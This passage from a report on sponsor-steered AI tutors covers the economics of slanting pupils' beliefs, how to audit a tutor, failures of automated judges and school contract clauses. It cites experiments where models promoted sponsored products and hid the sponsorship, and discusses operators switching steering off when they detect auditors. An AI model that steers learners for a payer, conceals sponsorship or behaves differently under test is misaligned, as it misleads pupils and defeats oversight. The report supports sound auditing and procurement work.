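| Monthly lessons, a month after the last | 3.3 points | 13,300 | $75 |
| Monthly lessons, half undone by other teaching | 1.7 points | 6,700 | $150 |

Suppose each of those pupils buys one extra can a week and the company earns 20 cents on each can, or about $10 a year per pupil. With monthly lessons, the company would need about seven years of extra sales to recover its money, and the change in belief might not last that long. With a single lesson, it would need more than thirty years. A company interested only in pupils' purchases would probably prefer an ordinary advertisement. It might still pay for the lessons if it expected them to reduce support for a sugar tax.

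The estimate depends most on how often the steered lesson recurs and how much other teaching corrects it, and no experiment has measured either for a tutor. To fill this gap, researchers would randomly assign classes to one of two versions of the same tutor for a term, differing only in whether the lessons favor a sponsor's interest. They would test pupils' beliefs at the end of the term and a year later, and record what teachers had taught about the subject. To avoid misleading children, they could compare two accurate lessons that differ only in emphasis, get parents' consent, and teach the missing material afterwards.

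Such a study would have to be large. In the surveys by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If pupils' answers varied as much, a simple comparison would need about 900 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3.3 points, and about 20,000 for a shift of 0.7 points. Testing pupils beforehand would reduce these numbers, but assigning whole classes to each group would increase them, because classmates share a teacher and tend to give similar answers. Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on real learners.

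## Auditing a tutor in use

Experiments show that many models promote a sponsor's product when an operator asks them to, and that talking with a chatbot can shift people's beliefs. They don't show whether any particular tutor is steering learners today. To find out, an auditor, who might work for a school, a regulator or a university, has to test the tutor itself. Most auditors can't edit or even see the system prompt, so they need to compare the tutor with something close to the same tutor without the sponsor.

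### The procedure

1. List the tutor's sponsors and what each would like learners to believe or buy. The record of payers from tracing the money is the starting point.
2. Write questions on which those interests bear, and a similar number on which they don't. For a drinks company, these might be questions about sugar and weight gain, and questions about salt and blood pressure.
3. Choose a comparison to stand in for the tutor without the sponsor.
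4. Write down which differences would count as steering, how many conversations to hold and how to score them. Date the document before testing starts, so that nobody can later pick the measure with the most striking result.
5. Hold whole conversations under both conditions, switching between them throughout the day so that an update to the product affects both.
6. Remove anything that reveals the condition, such as ads and plan names, then shuffle the transcripts and give them to scorers who don't know which is which.
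7. Repeat the test every few months, and whenever the tutor gets a new model, sponsor or advertising policy.

Testing a tutor with single questions can miss a lot. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and found what it calls pedagogical failures in 17.7% of single exchanges and 77.8% of longer conversations. The simulated students pushed the tutor a little further towards bad practice with each message, so real lessons probably go wrong less often. Still, a slant could easily appear only in a tutor's third or fourth reply, when it chooses what to ask next.

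Scripting the learner's messages keeps them identical in both conditions, but the scripted replies sound odd when the tutor asks an unexpected question. A language model can also play the learner from a short description. Its replies fit better, but the two conversations soon diverge, so the auditor needs to run more of them.

The auditor should test the tutor through the same app or website that learners use, because benchmark scores obtained through an API don't reliably carry over to the chatbot, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026).

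### Comparisons that stand in for a tutor without the sponsor

#### Paid against free

ChatGPT carries ads on its Free and Go plans but not on Plus, so an auditor can ask the same questions on Free and Plus and compare the answers. The main difficulty is that the plans may run different models. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that chatbots cite on mental health, tested only free versions. This limited the researchers' ability to record which model had answered, and they warned that paying customers might see different behaviour.

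People on the Free plan can turn ads off, so the auditor can also compare two Free accounts, one with ads and one without. Both probably get the same model. However, this comparison can reveal only influence that stops when the ads stop. If a company had trained its model to suit advertisers, both accounts would get the same slanted answers.

Ads are also rare enough that averaging over all conversations can hide their effect. Rijo (2026), in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*, reports that ads appeared on 4.47% of the American queries in one company's data. At that rate, if an ad made a favourable answer 20 percentage points more likely, but only in the conversation where it appeared, the average effect would be about 0.9 points. The auditor should therefore choose subjects that attract ads and record when one appears. Simply comparing conversations with and without ads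 would be misleading, because the subject affects both whether an ad appears and how the tutor answers.

#### Before against after

An auditor can compare a tutor's lessons from before and after a new deal or policy. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and in Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August. Someone who had saved lessons on sugar or credit cards could compare them with lessons given after the rules changed. Few people save a chatbot's answers before they have a reason to, so a school should start collecting them when it adopts a tutor.

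This comparison is limited because other things change at the same time. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers. As Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* acknowledges, OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between July and September, and the test can't separate the effect of an update from that of the new settings.

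#### One country against another

Comparing countries can help separate the effects of advertising from those of a model update. Between 9 February and 26 March, OpenAI was testing ads in the United States but not in Canada. If answers about sugar changed by the same amount in both countries, a model update is a better explanation than advertising. Cantoni and colleagues used this method to study China's textbooks. When ads reached Europe in August, OpenAI left personalised targeting off there at first, according to Rijo, so an auditor could also compare places with and without it.

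If a government sponsors the tutor, an auditor could ask about El Salvador's mass arrests through a Salvadoran school account and through an account in Guatemala. The language would be the same, but the tutor might draw on different local news and curricula, so the auditor should also ask about another country's arrests.

#### Sponsor against a matched rival

Some tutors have no unsponsored version to compare against. To test Khanmigo, whose owner receives money from the ExxonMobil Foundation, an auditor might compare how it teaches the drawbacks of oil with how it teaches those of coal. When the audit concerns a brand, the best comparison is a competitor of similar size, price and reputation.

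A competitor is a poor comparison when the whole industry wants the same thing, such as a lesson on diet that leaves out soft drinks. The auditor should instead compare how the tutor covers soft drinks with how it covers something equally important that no sponsor cares about, such as salt.

### A worked example

The best design combines two of these comparisons. In an invented example, a company that sells a revision app advertises on a tutor's free tier. An auditor asks the tutor how to prepare for a biology exam, counts the conversations in which it mentions the app favourably, and does the same for rival apps.

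| | Free tier, with ads | Paid tier, without ads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's app | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Rival apps, on average | 20% | 19% | 1 point |

The free tier mentions the sponsor's app more often, but it also mentions rivals slightly more often. The estimated effect is what remains after subtracting that general tendency:

(30 − 18) − (20 − 19) = 11 percentage points

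This result could be misleading if the two tiers run different models. Suppose the free tier runs a smaller model that tends to mention famous apps, and the sponsor's app is the most famous one. Without any sponsorship, that model might have mentioned the app in 27% of conversations. The difference between models would then account for (27 − 18) − (20 − 19) = 8 of the 11 points, and the sponsorship for only 3. Subtracting the rivals' figures doesn't correct for this, because the rivals are less famous.

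An auditor can check for this in two ways. One is to see whether the free tier also favours a famous brand that doesn't sponsor the tutor and sells something else, such as calculators. If it does, fame is a likely cause. The other is to repeat the test on the free tier with ads turned off, if the operator allows it. If the sponsor's figure barely changes, the ads themselves are probably not the cause, although training could be.

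The arithmetic works for beliefs as well as products. The auditor would count lessons that name soft drinks as a major source of added sugar, and compare them with lessons that mention the link between salt and blood pressure, which takes the place of the rival apps. If the tutor left out soft drinks to suit a sponsor, the result would be negative.

### How many conversations to hold

A tutor's answers vary from run to run, so small samples produce false alarms and miss real effects. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two percentages the auditor wants to tell apart, written as decimals, and p̄ their average. The number of conversations needed in each condition is about

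n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a tutor with no real difference will still trigger a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five.

| Change to detect | Conversations in each condition |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 55% (the earlier soft drinks example) | 25 |
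| From 90% to 85% | 686 |
| From 5% to 10% | 435 |
| From 5% to 7% | 2,213 |

Detecting a small omission therefore takes many more conversations than detecting a large one. In the revision app example, 435 conversations on each tier would leave a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

These numbers hold only if every conversation is independent. Conversations from one account aren't, because the tutor may remember earlier ones. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per account and ρ is how similar they are, from 0 to 1. With 15 conversations per account and a ρ of 0.1, the 435 becomes 1,044. Using only one free account and one paid account would be far worse, because any quirk of either account would look like an effect of the sponsor.

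*From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, shows how to measure random differences between accounts. The researchers created two accounts for each setting, with the same name, age and behaviour. Any difference between the two is random, so a sponsor effect has to be larger than that difference to be detected.

When an auditor asks each question under both conditions, the most informative pairs are those in which the two answers differ. *Just Ask for a Table* gives an example with 1,000 pairs of flight requests, each made up of an ordinary request and one that asked for a neutral table first. In 465 pairs only the ordinary request led to the sponsored flight, and in 6 pairs only the table request did. If asking for the table made no difference, those 471 pairs should have split about evenly.

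Testing many sponsors makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who checks 20 combinations of sponsor and topic at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the tutor isn't steering learners. The auditor should retest any surprising result with new conversations before accusing anyone.

The work also takes time. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compared chatbots with developer APIs, limited its queries to 150 every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, 870 conversations of six messages each would take more than four days of nonstop querying. The paper also warns that a platform's terms of service may forbid automated browsing, even for research.

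### Scoring omission, framing and choice of topic

**Omission.** Scorers can't reliably notice what is missing unless they know what to look for. Before the test, the auditor should ask several teachers with no link to the sponsor what a good answer would contain, and turn their replies into a checklist. A scorer then marks each point as present or absent. For the sugar question, some of the points could come from Malik and Hu's review.

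Answer length can distort this measure. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's messages to teenagers were about half as long after the teenage version launched as before. A tutor that writes half as much will leave more out, whoever pays for it, so the auditor should check whether the points a sponsor dislikes disappear more often than the others. If mentions of soft drinks fall from 90% to 55% while the other points fall from 88% to 84%, shorter answers can't explain most of the drop in soft drink mentions.

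**Framing.** Two answers can contain the same facts and leave different impressions. A scorer can record specific features, such as which cause of obesity comes first, how many words each cause gets, and whether the answer blames the product or the person who consumes it. Scorers can also compare two answers without knowing which condition each came from, and pick the one a drinks company would prefer.

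At least two people should score the same transcripts independently. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of their agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), AI coders identified advertising in software twice using the same written rules. The two passes agreed on 68 of 76 packages, for a kappa of 0.76. If scorers agree much less than that about framing, the auditor should tighten the rules before drawing conclusions.

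A tutor can steer learners by rarely raising a topic such as sugar, and asking it about sugar won't reveal the omission. To test for this, an auditor should make open requests, such as "Plan six lessons on healthy eating" or "What should I study next?", and count the topics in the replies. The count should include topics in the tutor's own questions and suggested next steps, since these can also steer a lesson.

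### How automated scoring goes wrong

Reading thousands of transcripts is tedious, so auditors usually have a language model score them. This can fail badly, as Maier and colleagues found when they rebuilt the sponsored-flight experiments from the published description. *Just Ask for a Table* reports three errors, none of which stopped the software or triggered a warning.

The first problem was the limit on the length of the judge's reply. Maier and colleagues had allowed the judge 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Some judges reason before they answer, and one of these used all 64 on reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded these empty replies as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original results suggested about 65%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens helped fix the problem.

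In another error, several models put their answer to the customer in a field meant for reasoning and left the usual field empty. The software saved a blank reply, so it missed the sponsored flights these models had mentioned. The researchers changed the software to read the reasoning field whenever the usual one was empty.

The remaining error arose because the judge could read the model's private reasoning. The judge was supposed to decide whether the model had told the customer about the sponsorship, but the reasoning contained the phrase "Sponsoring Partners:" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure. As a result, measured concealment was 3% instead of roughly 96%. Removing the reasoning before judging fixed the error.

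All three errors made the models look less influenced by sponsors than they were. An auditor working for a company that hoped for a clean result might have no reason to look further.

A few precautions would catch most such mistakes. The auditor should save every raw reply, count blank and "unclear" results separately for each condition, and include some human-written answers with known correct scores. People should also score a random sample. If they check 300 automated scores and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

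How well judges agree also depends on what they have to decide. Maier and colleagues compared three judges in pairs and found that agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.84 on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight, but between 0.14 and 0.56 on whether it concealed the sponsorship. A language model can therefore probably check whether a lesson mentions soft drinks, but people should score the framing. An auditor should also avoid using a company's own model to judge that company's tutor.

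### What a test from outside can miss

#### Steering aimed at certain learners

A tutor's average effect on learners' beliefs can be small even when its effect on a few of them is large. A sponsor might care only about learners who are old enough to buy its product, or who seem undecided about a policy. Auditors usually look for this kind of targeting with sock puppets, which are accounts for invented people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to run these accounts and separates each invented person's attributes from their behaviour, so that a researcher can change one attribute and keep the rest the same.

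The number of profiles grows quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with two values each make 32 profiles, and 435 conversations for each would total 13,920 per condition. An auditor can't cover every combination, so they should start with the learners each sponsor would most like to reach.

New accounts may also behave differently from old ones. Common Sense Media had testers discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, and OpenAI sent the linked parents no alerts. The few alerts that came were for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after a parent and teenager have been linked for about three hours. That may explain some of the missing alerts, but testers had linked some of the accounts for longer. An auditor should use each account for several weeks before testing a tutor that remembers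 its pupils.

#### Behaviour that changes under test

An operator could recognise an auditor's accounts because they are new, send messages at a steady pace and repeat the same questions. It could then hide steering by switching it off for those accounts. Slower testing and more varied wording make the accounts harder to recognise, and adult students can share real conversations for comparison. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* points out that audits with real people are hard to scale and don't let the researcher change one attribute at a time, so it is worth using test accounts as well as students' conversations.

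The product may also vary without any intent to deceive. During one crisis conversation, ChatGPT told a Common Sense Media tester that they were giving feedback on a new version and asked which of two replies they preferred. Companies run such trials constantly, so two test accounts may be using different versions of the tutor on the same day.

#### Effects of training

If a sponsor's material influenced the model during training, the tutor may have the same slant in every subscription plan and country, and comparing them would then show no difference. Comparing the tutor with another company's model doesn't solve this, because the two differ in many other ways. An outside auditor can show that the tutor mentions soft drinks less often than a teacher would, but can't tell whether a sponsor or ordinary bias is responsible.

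For these reasons, an outside test doesn't justify concluding that a tutor does no steering. A good report gives the smallest effect the test could have detected and the sponsors, topics and kinds of learner it covered.

### What access to the company's records adds

Logs record the questions that real learners asked, which model answered and what material it retrieved. An auditor with logs can count how many learners received a slanted lesson and doesn't have to guess which learners to imitate. Because the logs contain children's conversations, the operator should remove names and let the auditor work on the operator's secure system.

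Some systems could log each answer as it stood before an ad was added. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) describes a theoretical system that first writes an answer without regard to money and then blends it with an ad. An auditor could compare the two versions of every answer. In this proposal, a commercial agreement can set how much weight the ad gets, so the auditor should also ask to see that agreement.

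An auditor with access to the tutor's system prompts can run a direct paired test, asking the same questions under different prompts. A dated history of the system prompt is more useful than the current version alone because it shows, for example, whether a line about exercise appeared the week after a drinks company signed a contract. The auditor can also run old versions of the prompt on the current model, so that model updates don't affect the comparison.

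The best evidence of drift comes from **revenue experiments**, in which a company compares product changes by how much money they bring in. The auditor should ask for a list of the experiments, the measure that decided each one and a sample of answers from both versions. Scoring those answers for omissions would show whether the versions that earned more also left out more about a sponsor's product.

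A company can also keep a small, randomly chosen group of learners, for a year or more, on a version of the tutor that no revenue experiment has changed. Because the group is random, a difference between its lessons and everyone else's is good evidence of what the experiments did. A buyer gets none of this access automatically and has to ask for it in the contract.

### Existing tools and measurements

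Researchers have built tools that could help with such an audit and have measured advertising in ChatGPT. None of the work below tests whether a sponsor changes what a tutor teaches.

#### Detecting advertisements

Some researchers train software to recognise advertising in generated text. Mordo and colleagues mention early work that used language models for this purpose, and *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) covers different styles of ad in answers that draw on retrieved documents. Such a detector could flag a lesson that praises a revision app, but it can't distinguish paid praise from sincere praise. It would also miss omissions, such as a lesson that leaves out soft drinks, because there is no text to flag.

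Auditors can also check a tutor's links for advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues studied servers that supply AI agents with outside tools, such as product search. They found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of the 101,363 servers they could examine. But only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled, so a tutor that used one of these servers to find a textbook could pass on an ad that neither its operator nor the learner recognised.

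Ordinary ad-blocking lists would have caught 4.5% of the ad links. About 42% of the links contained a code that earns somebody a commission. An auditor can look for such a code without opening the link. Pouryousef and colleagues did not click the ads, to avoid costing the advertisers money. The same concern would apply to auditing OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, since a user reaches one by clicking an ad.

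#### SafeTutors

Hazra and colleagues built SafeTutors from 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations. It covers 48 specific risks, including one-sided claims, hidden sources and a tutor that replaces the intended curriculum with its own. An auditor could borrow these categories for a scoring guide.

However, SafeTutors has no condition with a sponsored tutor, so it can't distinguish steering from bias or poor teaching. Most sponsors would also care less about its three subjects than about nutrition, climate, money or history. It would test for steering if it added those subjects and included a sponsor in the system prompt for half of the conversations.

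#### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a 2026 study by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. Lurie's team created 91 accounts for invented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

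Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so the odds would be about a third lower in a neighbourhood $20,000 richer. The reason is unclear from the study. Advertisers may have chosen those audiences, or the conversations may have differed. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they caution that the sample was too small to settle the question.

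The ads appeared clearly apart from ChatGPT's answers. This suggests that OpenAI follows one part of its separation rule, but advertising can change an answer even when the ad is displayed separately. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also focuses on who sees the ads. If the researchers kept the full answers, someone could reuse them to check whether ChatGPT treats advertisers better than matched rivals.

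#### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, mainly because it often failed to direct teenagers in a crisis to help. The testers also tested study mode by repeatedly giving ChatGPT a set of geometry problems and a history essay, and found that a new "Show me the answer" button let students skip the tutoring.

They found no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but did see frequent product recommendations with photographs, prices and links to buy. They didn't test whether any seller's payment or favour influenced these recommendations. They also tested whether OpenAI's software would recognise a child using an adult's account. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, testers behaved like young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never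 switched the accounts to the teenage version, so a child on such an account could see ads.

The method has gaps that matter for a steering audit. Common Sense Media didn't calculate how well its scorers agreed, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out eight principles for assessing products, none of which covers whether a payer influences the answers. It also discloses that makers of some of the evaluated products help fund the work. The harsh rating suggests that this funding didn't soften Common Sense Media's view of ChatGPT, but a school that relies on such ratings should also check who funds them.

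## Writing the contract

A school that wants to audit a tutor properly needs the tutor's instructions, its logs and permission to publish the results. Suppliers rarely volunteer these, so the best time to ask is before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale. Eight kinds of clause are relevant to steering: those on who pays the supplier, paid influence, learner data, instructions, model changes, audits, damages and the right to leave.

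### Documents that schools already use

American school districts often sign the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, which the lawyer Mark Williams wrote with members of the Student Data Privacy Consortium. EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* reports that districts and suppliers have signed more than 222,000 such agreements since 2016. In England, the Department for Education publishes product safety standards, *Generative AI*, which it extended in January 2026. The standards are guidance, so a school that wants to enforce them has to write them into its contract.

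The most ambitious document is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Microsoft signed in September. The academy trains teachers to use AI. It is part of a five-year, $23 million partnership between a teachers' union and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). Microsoft therefore helps fund the body that enforces the standard against it. Anthropic and OpenAI had not signed by early September.

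Contracts for particular tutors are harder to find. One public example is the *Services Agreement* that OpenAI and California State University signed in January 2025 for ChatGPT Edu.

### Payers and paid influence

A disclosure clause gives the buyer the list of payers that an outsider has to piece together from tax returns. A supplier could comply on paper by naming the fund that passed on a gift instead of the person who chose it. An operator with 100,000 advertisers could also send a list too long for anyone to use. A threshold and a duty to name the original source deal with both problems:

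> The Supplier will name everyone who provided more than 1% of its income or of the Tutor's budget in the past two years. It will also name everyone who provided teaching material or had a say in what the Tutor teaches, whatever the amount. Where money came through an intermediary, the Supplier will name its original source. It will report any change within 30 days.

The buyer also needs a promise that these payers won't affect the teaching. OpenAI's separation rule is a promise of this kind, but it doesn't clearly cover OpenAI's own interests. A supplier could also keep its written answers free of influence while selling places in the ranking of sources, or keep whichever version of the tutor earned more and so let it drift. The clause therefore has to cover training, retrieval, memory and product tests:

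> The Supplier will not let any payment, favour or commercial interest, including its own, change the Tutor's answers, questions, sources or choice of topics. This applies to how the Supplier trains, instructs and tests the Tutor. The Supplier will not use revenue to choose between versions of the Tutor.

A supplier could sign this and change nothing, so the contract should also entitle the buyer to see the records of revenue experiments each year. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that regulators require companies to separate the teams that optimise advertising from those that align the model. A buyer can ask for the same separation and for the name of any manager who oversees both teams. If a paired test finds a gap larger than an agreed size, and a second test confirms it, the contract can give the supplier 30 days to explain the gap from its records and let the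 buyer treat an unexplained gap as a breach.

England's standards come closest to this clause. They forbid steering users towards paid options through biased wording, and "blending pedagogical assistance with advertisements or promotional content". A donor that wanted climate change played down in a lesson might not break either rule, because it has nothing to sell to pupils. The standards also forbid misleading users, which might cover an omission, but a supplier could dispute that.

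The academy's standard bars Microsoft from designing a system to generate content that it "knows is materially false or misleading". This would prohibit a lesson that denied any link between sugar and weight gain, but probably not one that made only true statements about exercise.

### Learner data

Limits on data weaken the owner's incentive to prolong chats and make it harder for a sponsor to reach the learners it most wants to persuade. Existing agreements are strongest on data. Under the California State agreement, OpenAI can't train models on the university's content or profit from university data in ways the contract doesn't provide for. The academy's standard bans any use of student data for advertising.

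The contract's definitions can still leave a supplier loopholes. The standard privacy agreement bans targeted advertising, but the ban doesn't cover contextual advertising, which depends only on the current page or query. A supplier might argue that it can show an ad for a test-preparation firm beside a question about revision, although another line of the agreement restricts commercial use of student data. The agreement also lets the supplier use data without names to improve its products. The academy's standard similarly lets Microsoft use de-identified technical data to improve its products, so it doesn't rule out the revenue experiments that cause drift.

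According to EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*, the current privacy agreement doesn't mention AI or model training. A district that uses the agreement to buy an AI tutor has to add terms covering them. The simplest wording bans all advertising and paid recommendations in the school's version of the tutor, whatever data they use.

Strict deletion rules can make an audit harder. The academy intends to delete its own session data when each session ends, unless it has chosen to keep the data for an educational purpose. Once the data is deleted, nobody could recover a slanted lesson. England's standards, by contrast, expect products to record pupils' prompts and the tutor's replies. To protect privacy and still allow audits, a buyer can have the supplier keep a random sample of lessons for two years, with names removed. But as Sparks notes, pupils may still be identifiable without their names, so the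 sample should stay on a secure system that only a few approved people can access.

### Instructions and model changes

The easiest way for a sponsor to influence a tutor may be to have a single line added to its system prompt, which is why the school needs access to that prompt. But the supplier might show only the part that the school can edit, or delete the line before handing over the current version. The clause should therefore require the supplier to disclose every instruction the model receives and the rules for ranking sources, with a dated history of both. A supplier may reasonably object that publishing all this would help its competitors. In that case, the supplier could let an auditor read everything in confidence and publish only the lines that concern a payer.

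Reading the prompt doesn't show how the tutor will behave. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 middle-school teachers who built their own chatbots. The software copied each teacher's purpose and rules into the system prompt, but the chatbots' behaviour matched the rules in only 70.4% of cases and the purpose in 59.3%. The auditor therefore needs to read the prompt and also run it on a copy of the tutor where lines of the prompt can be removed.

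A new model can change a lesson even if the prompt stays the same. OpenAI may update California State's service at any time, and has to notify the university only if an update materially reduces functionality. A tutor that stopped mentioning soft drinks would not have lost functionality in the ordinary sense. The academy's standard is better because Microsoft has to give notice of material changes to how the AI operates and let the school manage the settings, though the notice could still contain little more than "improved responses".

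A useful notice of a new version would come 30 days ahead and include the old and new versions' answers to a fixed set of questions, some of which the buyer keeps secret until the test. The supplier should also keep the old version available for another 60 days so that an auditor can compare the two. Urgent security fixes would need an exception that allows notice afterwards.

### Audits that the buyer can publish

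An audit clause makes a supplier that steers learners' beliefs more likely to be caught, and publishing the findings gives it more to lose. The California State agreement gives the university some audit rights, but they mostly concern security, records and the performance of the contract. OpenAI provides its auditors' reports as confidential documents, and the university may also arrange a confidential audit at its own expense to the extent the law requires. The agreement bans reverse engineering and extracting data in ways the service doesn't permit, and a supplier might argue that running thousands of automated test questions breaks those rules.

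Under the standard privacy agreement, the supplier conducts or arranges its own yearly security audit and can redact the report. The auditor checks who can access the data, not what pupils read, so a tutor could pass every audit while steering pupils' beliefs in every lesson.

The academy's standard contains a much better model, but for a different subject. Within 12 months, Microsoft has to fund independent research on how AI products perform for different groups of pupils. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, who control the questions, the methods and the publication, and Microsoft can't delay or edit the results. Extending the same freedom to steering would take only a few lines:

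> The Buyer and any independent auditor it chooses may test the Tutor through ordinary accounts and through a copy whose instructions they can change. They may publish their methods and results after giving the Supplier 14 days to point out errors, personal data or security risks. The Supplier may reply but may not prevent publication. No other term of this contract limits these rights.

The last sentence protects the auditor from the ban on reverse engineering. A supplier could still defeat the clause by providing a test copy that differs from the real tutor, so the auditor should put the same questions to both and check that the answers are similar.

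### Leaving

Customers can drop a supplier more easily after a scandal if they have the right to take their data with them. California State can download its data within 30 days of the contract's end. The academy's standard gives schools at least 30 days to export theirs for free. A supplier could meet either rule with a huge file that no other AI tutor can read, so a school should try moving one class's records to another product before it renews.

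The cost of leaving can also keep a buyer in a contract. If California State ends its contract early without cause, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due at once. A contract should therefore define confirmed steering as cause for ending it early and require a refund for the unused months.

A sale of the company deserves the same protection, because a new owner may be a new sponsor. The standard privacy agreement lets the supplier announce a sale up to 60 days after it closes, and the district can then leave if it reasonably believes the new owner won't keep the terms. The state contract form used by the New Hampshire Department of Education (2024) is stricter, because a change of control takes effect under the contract only with the state's written consent. The form also lets the state inspect the contractor's books and leave for any reason with 30 days' notice. The New Hampshire Department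 of Education (2026) used this form for Tutor.com, an online tutoring service, so a public buyer can get such terms from a tutoring company.

### How the documents compare

The California State column covers the contract's main terms on service, security, warranties and liability.

| Clause | Standard privacy agreement | England's standards | Academy's standard | California State and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
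| Disclosure of payers | No | No | No | No |
| No paid influence on teaching | No | Partly, for advertisements and paid options | Partly, for content known to be false or misleading | No |
| Limits on learner data | Yes, with gaps for contextual ads | Yes, commercial use needs a lawful basis | Yes | Yes |
| Access to prompts and their history | No | No | No, only general documentation | No |
| Audits the buyer can publish | No | No | Only on equity and accessibility | No, audits are confidential |
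| Notice of model changes | Only for new products or kinds of data | Testing, but no notice to schools | Yes, if material | Only if functionality falls |
| Damages | No fixed sum | No | Under the school's own contract | Capped, with exceptions |
| Exit with data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Districts need to take some care even when relying on the academy's standard. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the protections cover every district from 1 November, whether or not it acts. But the text commits Microsoft to applying the terms to customers who have opted in, and to offering them to others on request. K-12 Dive reports that districts can add the terms without renegotiating, so a district loses little by requesting them in writing. The standard also excludes general-purpose products, which many students use as tutors, and Microsoft can withdraw from it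 with 60 days' notice.

Suppliers often certify themselves. Nine days after the department released the updated standards, the English company Teachmate (2026) published a table showing how it met them. Teachmate had helped to develop the standards and may well comply, but Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools did not yet comply. A buyer should ask for the test results behind each line of such a table.

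### Paying for results

Some districts hope to improve tutoring by paying less when it doesn't work. In an outcomes-based contract, part of the price depends on whether pupils use the service and reach agreed goals. For example, a district might pay $60 for every pupil and another $40 for each one who passes a reading test. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting (2026), which promotes these contracts, counted 46 of them worth $28 million in 2025. Suppliers earned 70% of the money that depended on results.

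KQED's *How Can Schools Ensure Their Vendors Deliver Results For Students?* describes an evaluation that the Center commissioned from the research organisation WestEd. WestEd compared pupils who scored just below the cutoff for extra help, and so received it, with similar pupils who scored just above. Only four of the ten programmes allowed this comparison, partly because schools had given spare places to pupils who weren't supposed to have them. Three of the four raised achievement, including an AI reading tutor that helped seven- and eight-year-olds but not older pupils.

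The contracts may not explain the good results, because each district also received about $80,000 worth of coaching. Interviews in *Exploring the Potential of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, by Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb, suggest that the approach improves cooperation and record-keeping but exposes suppliers to financial risk. Some suppliers in WestEd's study reported losing money. A tutor company in that position might find a sponsor's steady payments more attractive, though neither study examined this.

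Test scores would hardly ever reveal steering. A reading test has no questions about sugar, and a biology test might have one question in 40 about soft drinks. If a slanted lesson made another 20 pupils in 100 get that question wrong, the average score would fall by only half a percentage point, which slightly better teaching of any other topic would hide. The supplier could earn both its full bonus and the sponsor's money. A district that prefers to pay by results could hold back part of the price until independent teachers have checked a sample of lessons for agreed content.

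### Setting the damages

In the drinks company example, steering pays if the $1 million offer exceeds the chance of discovery times the operator's loss (B > p × L), which is $30 million before any damages. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the total loss has to exceed

$1 million / 0.02 = $50 million

so damages must add more than $20 million. If the chance is 10%, a total loss above $10 million is enough, and no damages are needed.

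Discovery doesn't always lead to payment, because the buyer still has to prove its case. If it succeeds in a share q of cases, the damages D must satisfy

D > (B/p − $30 million) / q

| Chance of discovery | Damages needed if the buyer always wins | If it wins half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $70 million | $140 million |
| 2% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 3% | $3.3 million | $6.7 million |
| 10% | None | None |

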